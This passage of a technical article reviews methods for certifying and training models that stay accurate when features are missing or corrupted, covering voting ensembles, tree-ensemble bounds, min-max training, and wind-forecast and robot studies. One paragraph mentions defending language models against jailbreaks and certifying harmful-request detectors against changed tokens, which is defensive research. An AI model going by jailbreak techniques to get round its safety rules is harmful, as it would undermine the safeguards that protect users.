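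Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their voting ensembles with a version of randomized ablation for which Jia and colleagues had proved a tighter guarantee. For the two tabular datasets, they counted a prediction as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15 per cent of the true house price.

| Data set | Features | Median certificate, blocks | Accuracy, blocks | Median certificate, random subsets | Accuracy, random subsets |
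|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ames (house prices) | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

The block ensembles took 0.1 to 7.3 milliseconds to certify a prediction, while random subsets took 0.3 to 5.4 seconds because each prediction required 100,000 runs. On Weather and Ames, the block ensembles used boosted decision trees and the random subsets used linear models, which could account for some of the difference. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the block ensembles still had the better median certificate and accuracy when both used linear models.

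*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) lists defending language models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules) among the current uses of random subsets. It also introduces a new guarantee for explanations. If an attacker changes a prediction by altering a few features, the explanation's highest-ranked features should include some of the altered ones.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies detectors of harmful requests with a related method that replaces random tokens (words or parts of words) instead of hiding them. With a million samples per request, a detector based on GPT-4o tolerated 2.02 changed tokens on average. According to the paper, its certificates are fairly close to the limit set by meaning, since changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless.

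*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by calibrating a fast test to imitate a slower certificate. The calibration limits how often the test wrongly approves an input, but only on average over inputs. An evaluator could therefore use the test to estimate how many predictions are safe, but not to prove that a particular patient's diagnosis is safe.

### Cheap bounds first, enumeration for the rest

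Voters can be more accurate if their feature sets overlap, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that counting the tolerated changes exactly is then NP-hard in general. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) deal with this in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* by using quick bounds to settle most inputs.

To withstand $b$ changed features, they divide the features at random into $2b+1$ blocks and train one decision tree on each, so $b$ changes can affect only a minority of the trees. They repeat this several times with new random blocks and let all the trees vote. Each feature can now affect one tree per round. They check each correctly classified input in three steps:

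1. For each feature, count the correct trees that test it on the way to their prediction. Assume that changing the feature makes all of them wrong, and that trees already wrong stay wrong. Add up the $b$ largest counts. If the total is too small to overturn the majority, the input is safe.
2. Otherwise, go through every set of $b$ features and count the trees it can affect, counting each tree only once. If no set affects enough trees, the input is safe.
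3. Otherwise, try the actual attacks, using the thresholds in the trees to decide which values to test.

Suppose an attacker has a budget of two features and 12 of 15 trees are correct, so the attack must make five more trees wrong. Features X and Y each affect three correct trees, and every other feature affects at most one. The two largest counts add up to six, so step 1 cannot rule out an attack. But if X and Y have two of these trees in common, together they affect only four, and step 2 proves the input is safe.

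In a longer version of the study, Calzavara et al. (2021) tested forests of about 300 trees on a breast cancer data set with 30 features. The times are averages per input.

| Features the attacker may change | Inputs left after step 1 | Inputs left after step 2 | Time to enumerate every input | Time with bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.26 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 8% | 7% | 1.05 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
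| 3 | 20% | 18% | 3,635 seconds | 36 seconds |

The bounds made enumeration unnecessary for 98, 93 and 82 per cent of inputs. With a budget of three, the time fell by a factor of 100 even though almost a fifth of the inputs still needed enumeration. Enumeration was probably quick for those inputs because many of them could be attacked, and it can stop at the first successful attack.

These certificates cover arbitrary corruption. If features can only be removed, an evaluator can tighten the bounds by counting a tree against a feature only when the replacement value changes the result of a test on the tree's current path. With 30 features and a budget of three, there are only 4,526 missing-feature patterns, so enumerating them all takes about five milliseconds per input at the earlier rate of one microsecond each. The bounds become more useful with hundreds of features or a larger budget.

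### What the guarantees cost

Dividing the features into blocks prevents each model from combining features from different blocks. One rule in the earlier fraud detector needed both X and Z, so no model can apply it if those features are in different blocks. Small blocks also contain little information. The CIFAR-10 ensemble with a median certificate of 13 pixels used 115 models that each received about nine pixels.

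The loss of accuracy can outweigh the protection. On WINE, a data set with 13 features, Calzavara et al. found by enumeration that three changes could reduce an ordinary random forest from 100 per cent accuracy to zero. Their block forest fell from 88.9 to 61.1 per cent. But a competing method that ended up always predicting the more common class scored 73.8 per cent under every attack. Evaluators should therefore compare certified accuracy with the accuracy of always predicting the more common class, as well as with that of the unprotected model.

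A bound can also be too loose to help. Calzavara et al. tested a forest built for two changes against attacks that made three. Its exact accuracy under attack was 64.9 per cent, but both bounds were zero. With a forest built for five changes, the exact accuracy was 81.6 per cent and the bounds were 80.7 and 81.6.

The voting certificates apply only to the ensemble, not to an ordinary neural network deployed in its place. For an ordinary network, Boumazouza and colleagues use a verifier to calculate the most that each feature could contribute to a change of class when it varies within a given range. If the total for a group of features is too small to change the class, the prediction stays the same even when the whole group varies at once. To cover missing features, the evaluator can let each range run from the feature's real value to its replacement value. On some networks, though, the bounds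 are so loose that the verifier cannot confirm the prediction even when no feature changes.

### Reporting both sides

If greedy search finds a pattern that causes 12 per cent error and a certificate rules out more than 20 per cent, the worst-case error is between 12 and 20 per cent. Suppose these figures come from 1,000 inputs, with a separate pattern for each. The model misclassifies 40 inputs on complete data, and greedy search finds patterns that cause errors on another 80, for a total of 120. The certificate proves that 800 correct predictions cannot change. The remaining 80 are undecided, so there could be as many as 200 errors.

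The evaluator should spend any remaining computer time on those 80 inputs. Each new attack raises the lower figure by 0.1 percentage points, and each new proof lowers the upper figure by the same amount. If an exact method settles all 80, the two figures become equal.

The two figures must describe the same model, data and budget. An evaluator concerned only with removal, or only with a shared pattern, can still take the upper figure from a certificate that allows corruption or per-example patterns. But the lower figure must come from a pattern the adversary in question could use.

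The same approach works for flip budgets. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified robustness to a median of eight changed pixels, so the median flip budget is at least nine, subject to sampling error. The best attack they tried needed a median of 31 pixels. That figure is approximate because they tested the attack on only 275 images and counted it as successful if the classifier abstained.

For readers to interpret such a result, a report must state:

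- the replacement value for each feature, and whether the deployed system uses the same one;
- the removal budget, and whether it counts single features or groups that fail together;
- whether the pattern is shared or chosen separately for each example;
- the search method, including the measure it maximises and its rules for ties and stopping;
- the number of model evaluations;
- for a certificate, the exact model it covers, whether it allows corruption or only removal, and its confidence level if it relies on sampling.

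## Training models against the worst pattern found

A developer who learns which missing features do the most damage can retrain the model to cope without them. But the retrained model relies more on other features, so it may have a different worst pattern. Robust training therefore has two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\alpha}\ L(\theta,\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\alpha$ ranges over the missing-feature patterns within the removal budget, and $L$ is the average loss. The inner problem is to find the worst pattern for fixed parameters, and the outer problem is to find the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss.

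Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity exactly, and a linear model adds up their weighted readings. The model treats a missing reading as zero, and the adversary may remove one sensor. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true value.

| Weights on sensors 1 and 2 | Both present | Sensor 1 missing | Sensor 2 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
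| 2/3 and 2/3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Ordinary training could produce either of the first two models, since both are perfect on complete data. Robust training produces the third, which has the lowest possible worst-case error, but its forecast is a third too high whenever both sensors work.

### Exact training for linear classifiers

Globerson and Roweis let the adversary choose a separate pattern for each example, so sorting solves the inner problem for a linear classifier. If $s_i$ is the sum of the $K$ largest contributions to the margin of example $i$, the worst-case hinge loss is $\max(0,\ 1 - \text{margin}_i + s_i)$. Training changes the weights, however, and with them the order of the contributions. They therefore replace the sorting step with a formula that holds for any weights:

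$$s_i = \min_{z,\ v_j \ge 0}\ Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad z + v_j \ge c_{ij}\ \text{for every } j$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $j$. The number $z$ acts as a threshold, and $v_j$ covers any part of a contribution above it. In the earlier example with contributions of 2, −2, 3 and −1, take $K=2$ and $z=2$. Only the contribution of 3 exceeds the threshold, by 1, so the formula gives $2\times 2+1=5$, the sum of the two largest contributions.

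The inner problem is now a minimisation, like the outer one, so the two merge into a single quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. The program has about one variable for each feature of each example, which Globerson and Roweis consider feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

In a synthetic experiment, the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant no matter how often the most important feature was missing. In a second experiment, classifiers trained on 50 images of each of two handwritten digits were tested with up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted at random. Across 12 pairs of digits, the robust classifier's error rose less than a non-robust classifier's.

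The best training budget was smaller than the number of pixels deleted from the test images. When 50 pixels were missing, the best budget for distinguishing 4 from 7 was 25, presumably because random deletion does less harm than adversarial deletion. Globerson and Roweis chose the budget using images with as many deletions as the test images, so the results assume that the developer knows roughly how many pixels will be missing.

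On a public spam dataset, the robust classifier did better than the support vector machine even with no words deleted. With only 50 training emails, the support vector machine may have relied too heavily on a few words. On emails from one researcher's own mailbox, the robust classifier kept its advantage until about 20 words were deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always predicting the more common class.

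In 2008, Dekel and colleagues proposed a linear program for the same task. It requires a certain margin when the adversary uses its whole budget, and a proportionally larger one when more of the important features remain. The full program has a separate condition for every set of features the adversary may leave, but a duality argument reduces it to a manageable size. The reduction is exact if every feature has an importance of 0 or 1. With other values, the adversary faces a knapsack problem, and the reduced program may overestimate the loss by a bounded amount.

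They also limit the size of each individual weight, which encourages the classifier to rely on many features. To show why this matters, they took data with 20 ordinary features and a fifth of the labels flipped at random, and added two features that were copies of the label. With one copy missing, neither a support vector machine nor their classifier made any errors. With both missing, the support vector machine's error rose to 47.7 per cent, while theirs was 22 per cent, close to the best possible. Testing only single removals would have shown no difference between the two classifiers.

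Dekel and colleagues later compared their own methods with Globerson and Roweis's against an adversary that removed the most valuable features from each example. The methods did about equally well on breast cancer and spam data, but Dekel and colleagues' did clearly better on two sets of handwritten digits. In the digit tests, removing an important pixel used up more of the adversary's budget. When every pixel counted equally, even a small budget was enough to ruin all the classifiers on one of the sets, so the digit results depend on the assumption that important pixels are harder to remove.

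Their linear program needed a server with 16 gigabytes of memory for one digit dataset, so they also developed a method that handles one example at a time. An adversary removes features from the example, and the algorithm adjusts only the weights of the features that remain. The final classifier uses the average weights from all steps.

### A greedy pattern, then a gradient step

Stratigakos and Andrianesis need one pattern for a whole data set and want to train neural networks as well as linear models, so sorting is not enough. They start with parameters fitted to complete data and repeat these steps:

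1. Run a greedy search on the training data to find a damaging pattern.
2. Apply that pattern to the training data and adjust the parameters by one gradient step to reduce the loss.
3. Run a new greedy search on separate validation data and record the loss under the pattern it finds.

They stop after 20 rounds without an improvement in the validation loss and keep the parameters that gave the lowest one.

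If all 24 wind readings may go missing, the two searches in each round take up to 600 loss measurements, compared with about 34 million for exhaustive search. Xu and Teng instead train against exact worst-case patterns from their mixed-integer solver, but finding these requires solving a new program for each input every time the parameters change.

Greedy search also determines which parameters to keep. If it misses the worst pattern for one model but finds it for another, the first model will look more robust. The loop may therefore select a model partly because greedy search works badly on it.

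### What Danskin's theorem requires

The gradient step reduces the loss under one fixed pattern, but the aim is to reduce the worst-case loss, $\phi(\theta)=\max_\alpha L(\theta,\alpha)$. Danskin's theorem connects the two. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its conditions: the set of patterns must be compact, as every finite set is, and the loss must have a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously. When the parameters move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

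$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\alpha \in A^*(\theta)}\ h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\alpha)$$

where $A^*(\theta)$ contains every pattern that ties for worst. If a single pattern is worst, the gradient of the loss under that pattern is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. With a finite number of patterns this is easy to see, because a pattern that is strictly worse than all the others remains so after a small enough change in the parameters.

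When several patterns tie for the highest loss, a training step against one of them may not reduce the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues concluded that a step against any of them would, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample.

The two-sensor model also shows how training against the worst pattern can raise the worst-case error. With both weights at 2/3, the error is 33 per cent under all three patterns. A gradient step for the pattern without sensor 1 increases only the weight on sensor 2, say to 0.7. This lowers the error without sensor 1 to 30 per cent but raises the error with both sensors present to 37 per cent. The original weights already minimised the worst-case error, so any step that changes it must raise it.

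Madry and colleagues' proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but not that it falls in the opposite direction. When patterns tie for worst, the loss can rise in both directions. Robust training tends to produce ties, because it lowers the loss under the worst pattern until another pattern becomes equally bad. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* proposes using several attacks to choose each step. On a set of small photographs, this improved robustness faster early in training, though the usual method did better on one common type of network.

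If a model is linear in its parameters, as the linear wind models are, ties are less serious. The squared error under each pattern is then convex in the parameters, and so is the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) includes the version of Danskin's theorem for this case. Under this theorem, the gradient for any exact worst pattern is a subgradient, which serves as a slope where the loss has a kink. Individual steps may raise the worst-case loss, but the loss still approaches its minimum if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

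That argument requires an exact worst pattern, which greedy search may not find. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an inexact solution to the inner problem can give a useless direction for updating the model, or none at all. The earlier inputs P and Q are an example. Greedy search removes c and then a, which gives P a loss of zero and Q a loss of 1. Q's remaining features are all zero, so changing the weights cannot reduce its loss. Training software would normally compute a gradient of zero and leave the model unchanged. The true worst pattern removes a and b and gives a total loss of 2, which training can reduce to 1 by raising the weight on the protected feature.

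Madry and colleagues defend inexact solutions, arguing that each step still reduces the loss for the attack it found. But *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that such a step can make the model more vulnerable to other attacks. A version of the theorem in *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) allows approximate maximisers, but greedy search gives no general guarantee of how close its pattern is to the worst.

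Stratigakos and Andrianesis acknowledge that they may not find the unique worst pattern, and point to the method's success in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that training against inexact attacks seems to work when the test uses the same type of attack. Most of that experience comes from images, where an attacker changes many pixels slightly. It provides little evidence about models with backup features, where a greedy pattern may cause only a small fraction of the damage that the worst pattern would.

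Even exact attacks do not guarantee that training converges. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that when the attacker and the developer take turns choosing their best response, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple setting where a robust solution exists. In the two-sensor case, a developer who retrains from scratch with sensor 1 missing may put all the weight on sensor 2, so the attacker removes sensor 2 next, and the process repeats.

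### Parameters that adapt to missing features

The 33 per cent error in the first example arises because the model uses the same weights whether or not a sensor is missing. If the model can detect a missing sensor, it can use weights of 1/2 when both sensors work and a weight of 1 on the remaining sensor when one fails. The error is then zero under every permitted pattern.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2024), in *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data*, develop regression models of this kind. Stratigakos and Andrianesis use a version in which the weights change linearly with the missing-feature pattern:

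$$\theta(\alpha) = w + D\alpha$$

The vector $w$ holds the weights for complete data, and the model adds the entry $D_{zj}$ to the weight on feature $z$ when feature $j$ is missing. For the two sensors, $w=(1/2, 1/2)$, and losing either one adds 1/2 to the weight on the other. In a neural network, every layer gets a similar correction.

Bertsimas and colleagues show that fitting some of these models is equivalent to learning a rule for filling gaps and a regression on the filled-in values at the same time. Suppose a forecast gives plant A a weight of 0.5, and the best estimate of A's reading is 0.8 times B's. Filling in A this way has the same effect as adding 0.4 to B's weight whenever A is missing. Learning both parts together can produce filled-in values that improve the forecast, even if they are not the most accurate estimates of the missing reading. When a value's chance of being missing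 depended strongly on the value itself, their methods improved accuracy on new data by 2 to 10 per cent.

For the wind forecast, the linear model has 24 removable readings, a weather-based forecast and a constant. It needs 600 corrections, far fewer than the number of weights in 16.8 million separate models. But the corrections for different missing features add up, which limits what the model can represent. Suppose features A and B can each stand in for the other, and C is a poor substitute for both. If only A or only B is missing, C should keep its usual weight, so each correction to that weight must be zero. If both are missing, C's weight should rise sharply, but the two corrections still add up to zero.

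### Splitting the set of patterns

Stratigakos and Andrianesis handle such combinations by dividing the patterns into subsets and fitting separate parameters to each. Earlier methods used a fixed partition based on the number of missing features, which puts losing the target plant's latest reading in the same subset as losing an old reading from a distant plant.

Their alternative learns the subsets as a tree. For each subset, they fit two models. The optimistic model assumes that nothing is missing except the features that define the subset, and its loss serves as a lower bound. The adversarial model comes from the training loop, and its loss under the greedy pattern serves as an upper bound. They take the subset with the largest relative gap between the two,

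$$\frac{\text{upper} - \text{lower}}{\text{lower}}$$

and find the single reading whose removal most harms its optimistic model. They then split the subset into patterns with that reading present and patterns with it missing, and repeat until they have enough subsets or all the gaps are small.

To make a forecast, the software finds the subset that contains the current pattern of missing features. It uses the optimistic parameters if nothing else is missing and the adversarial ones otherwise. When every reading arrives, it therefore uses the ordinary model, so robustness does not reduce accuracy in that case.

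The next table shows the first two splits for the adaptive linear model forecasting 15 minutes ahead, with losses multiplied by 100. The target is the plant whose output the model forecasts.

| Patterns in the subset | Lower | Upper | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 5.05 | 61.21 |
| Target's latest reading present | 0.08 | 0.28 | 2.40 |
| Target's latest reading missing | 0.14 | 4.71 | 32.42 |
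| Target's missing, neighbour's latest present | 0.14 | 0.52 | 2.71 |
| Both missing | 0.19 | 4.71 | 23.26 |

If the target's latest reading is present, the greedy pattern raises the loss only to 0.28, even though the adversary is allowed to remove the other 23 readings. If the target's latest reading is missing but the neighbour's is present, the loss rises to 0.52.

Stratigakos and Andrianesis label the gaps as percentages, but they appear to be plain ratios. They report a gap of 61.21 between a lower bound of 0.08 and an upper bound of 5.05. That difference is about 62 times the lower bound, or 6,200 per cent, and rounding can explain the small mismatch with 61.21. Their text also gives the gap for the second row as 0.28 per cent, but this seems to be the upper bound from the neighbouring column. Anyone who copies their stopping threshold of 0.1 per cent should check which unit the software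 uses.

The upper bound is not proven, because greedy search can miss a damaging pattern. When it does, the estimated gap is too small and the tree may leave that subset unsplit. The choice of which reading to split on has the same weakness as the first round of greedy search, which tests features one at a time, so it gives no basis for splitting on readings that can substitute for each other.

### The wind study

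Stratigakos and Andrianesis trained their method on half of the 2018 data from the eight wind plants and tested it on the other half. All the published results are for one 100-megawatt plant. In their simulated outages, a plant's reading had a 5, 10 or 20 per cent chance of going missing in each period, and a missing reading had a 0, 80 or 90 per cent chance of staying missing in the next. The baseline filled gaps with the last measured value.

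The table shows each model type's error on complete data, then the average improvement over the nine outage settings from using ten learned subsets instead of the fixed partition. Both partitions used adaptive parameters.

| Horizon | Linear model, complete data | Neural network, complete data | Improvement, linear | Improvement, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.58% | 2.76% | 39% | 32% |
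| 1 hour | 7.97% | 8.29% | 22% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 12.12% | 11.69% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 hours | 16.73% | 14.74% | 7% | 4% |

The improvement shrinks at longer horizons because the forecast relies more on the weather-based input, which never goes missing. Filling in the last value did best only when every gap lasted one period. The learned subsets performed almost as well in that case, and they performed better than filling in the last value when gaps were longer.

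In the most severe setting, the adaptive linear model's error in forecasting 15 minutes ahead was 16.06 per cent with one subset and 7.51 per cent with 20. Going from 20 subsets to 100 lowered it by only 0.08 percentage points. Two subsets were enough to beat filling in the last value, and five were enough to beat the fixed partition. Most of the benefit therefore came from a few readings, mainly from the target plant and its neighbours.

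That setting is extreme. With a 20 per cent chance of going missing and a 90 per cent chance of staying missing, each plant is missing two thirds of the time in the long run, and all eight are missing at once about 4 per cent of the time. An operator with more reliable equipment should expect a smaller benefit.

The comparison with the fixed partition also varies both the subsets and the training patterns. Stratigakos and Andrianesis trained the models for the learned subsets against greedy patterns, but the models for the fixed subsets against patterns drawn at random. The 39 per cent improvement could come from better subsets, harder training patterns, or both.

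All the outages in the tests were random, so the study measures average performance. It does not report the trained models' loss under the worst pattern, though its conclusion describes the method as hedging effectively against worst-case scenarios. It also never compares a greedy pattern with one found by exhaustive search. The worst pattern may have been easy to find, because the adversary could remove all 24 readings. If every removal increases the loss, the worst pattern is to remove everything, and greedy search is certain to find it. A limit of three or five removals would have been a harder test.

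An exact check of the linear models would have been quick. Their mean squared error depends on the data only through three kinds of average: the products of pairs of inputs, the products of each input and the target, and the square of the target. Once an evaluator has calculated these averages, testing a pattern takes about a microsecond, whatever the size of the data set, so testing all 16.8 million patterns would take about 17 seconds.

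### Random or adversarial removals in training

Removing features at random is the obvious alternative to training against an adversary, since it needs no search. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Admissable*, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They trained simulated robots to walk or hop forward with one sensor reading missing. They replaced the missing reading with zero and gave the program a list of zeros and ones marking which reading was missing.

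In the baseline, every reading was equally likely to be missing. In the adversarial version, they removed each reading in turn at regular intervals and measured the robot's average reward. They then made the readings whose loss hurt most more likely to go missing in later training:

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{a_i - l + \epsilon}$$

where $a_i$ is the average reward without reading $i$, $l$ is a lower limit on the reward, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $l=0$, a reading whose loss cuts the reward to 300 goes missing ten times as often as one whose loss leaves it at 3,000. Always removing the worst reading would be closer to the two-level problem, but Stahlhofen and colleagues chose random draws to avoid unstable training and to keep the robot from forgetting how to cope with other losses.

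Each robot was judged by its reward when its most important reading was missing. Adversarial training did better than training with random removals on all three robots, which had 11, 17 and 105 readings, and its advantage grew with the number of readings. The robot with 105 readings did catastrophically badly when trained with random removals. Random removal drops a crucial reading in only about one in 105 training runs, so the robot gets little practice without it.

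These results, averaged over five runs per robot, are good evidence for training against the worst single removal. They don't test greedy search, because with a budget of one removal, testing every reading is already an exhaustive search. Stahlhofen and colleagues leave larger budgets for future work. They also report only the reward under the worst removal, so it is unknown how much this training lowers the reward, if at all, when all of a robot's sensors work.

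A developer who does not trust any search to find the worst pattern can use a voting ensemble like those in the section on certificates. In *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted by an Adversary*, Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) recommend using validation data to choose how many features each voter sees.

A developer could use the wind data to test greedy training directly with more than one feature missing. They would train three copies of the linear model with a budget of three: one against random patterns, one against greedy patterns and one against the exact worst pattern. They would then measure each copy's worst-case loss by exhaustive search. Finding the exact worst of the 2,325 patterns would add only about 2.3 milliseconds to each training step.
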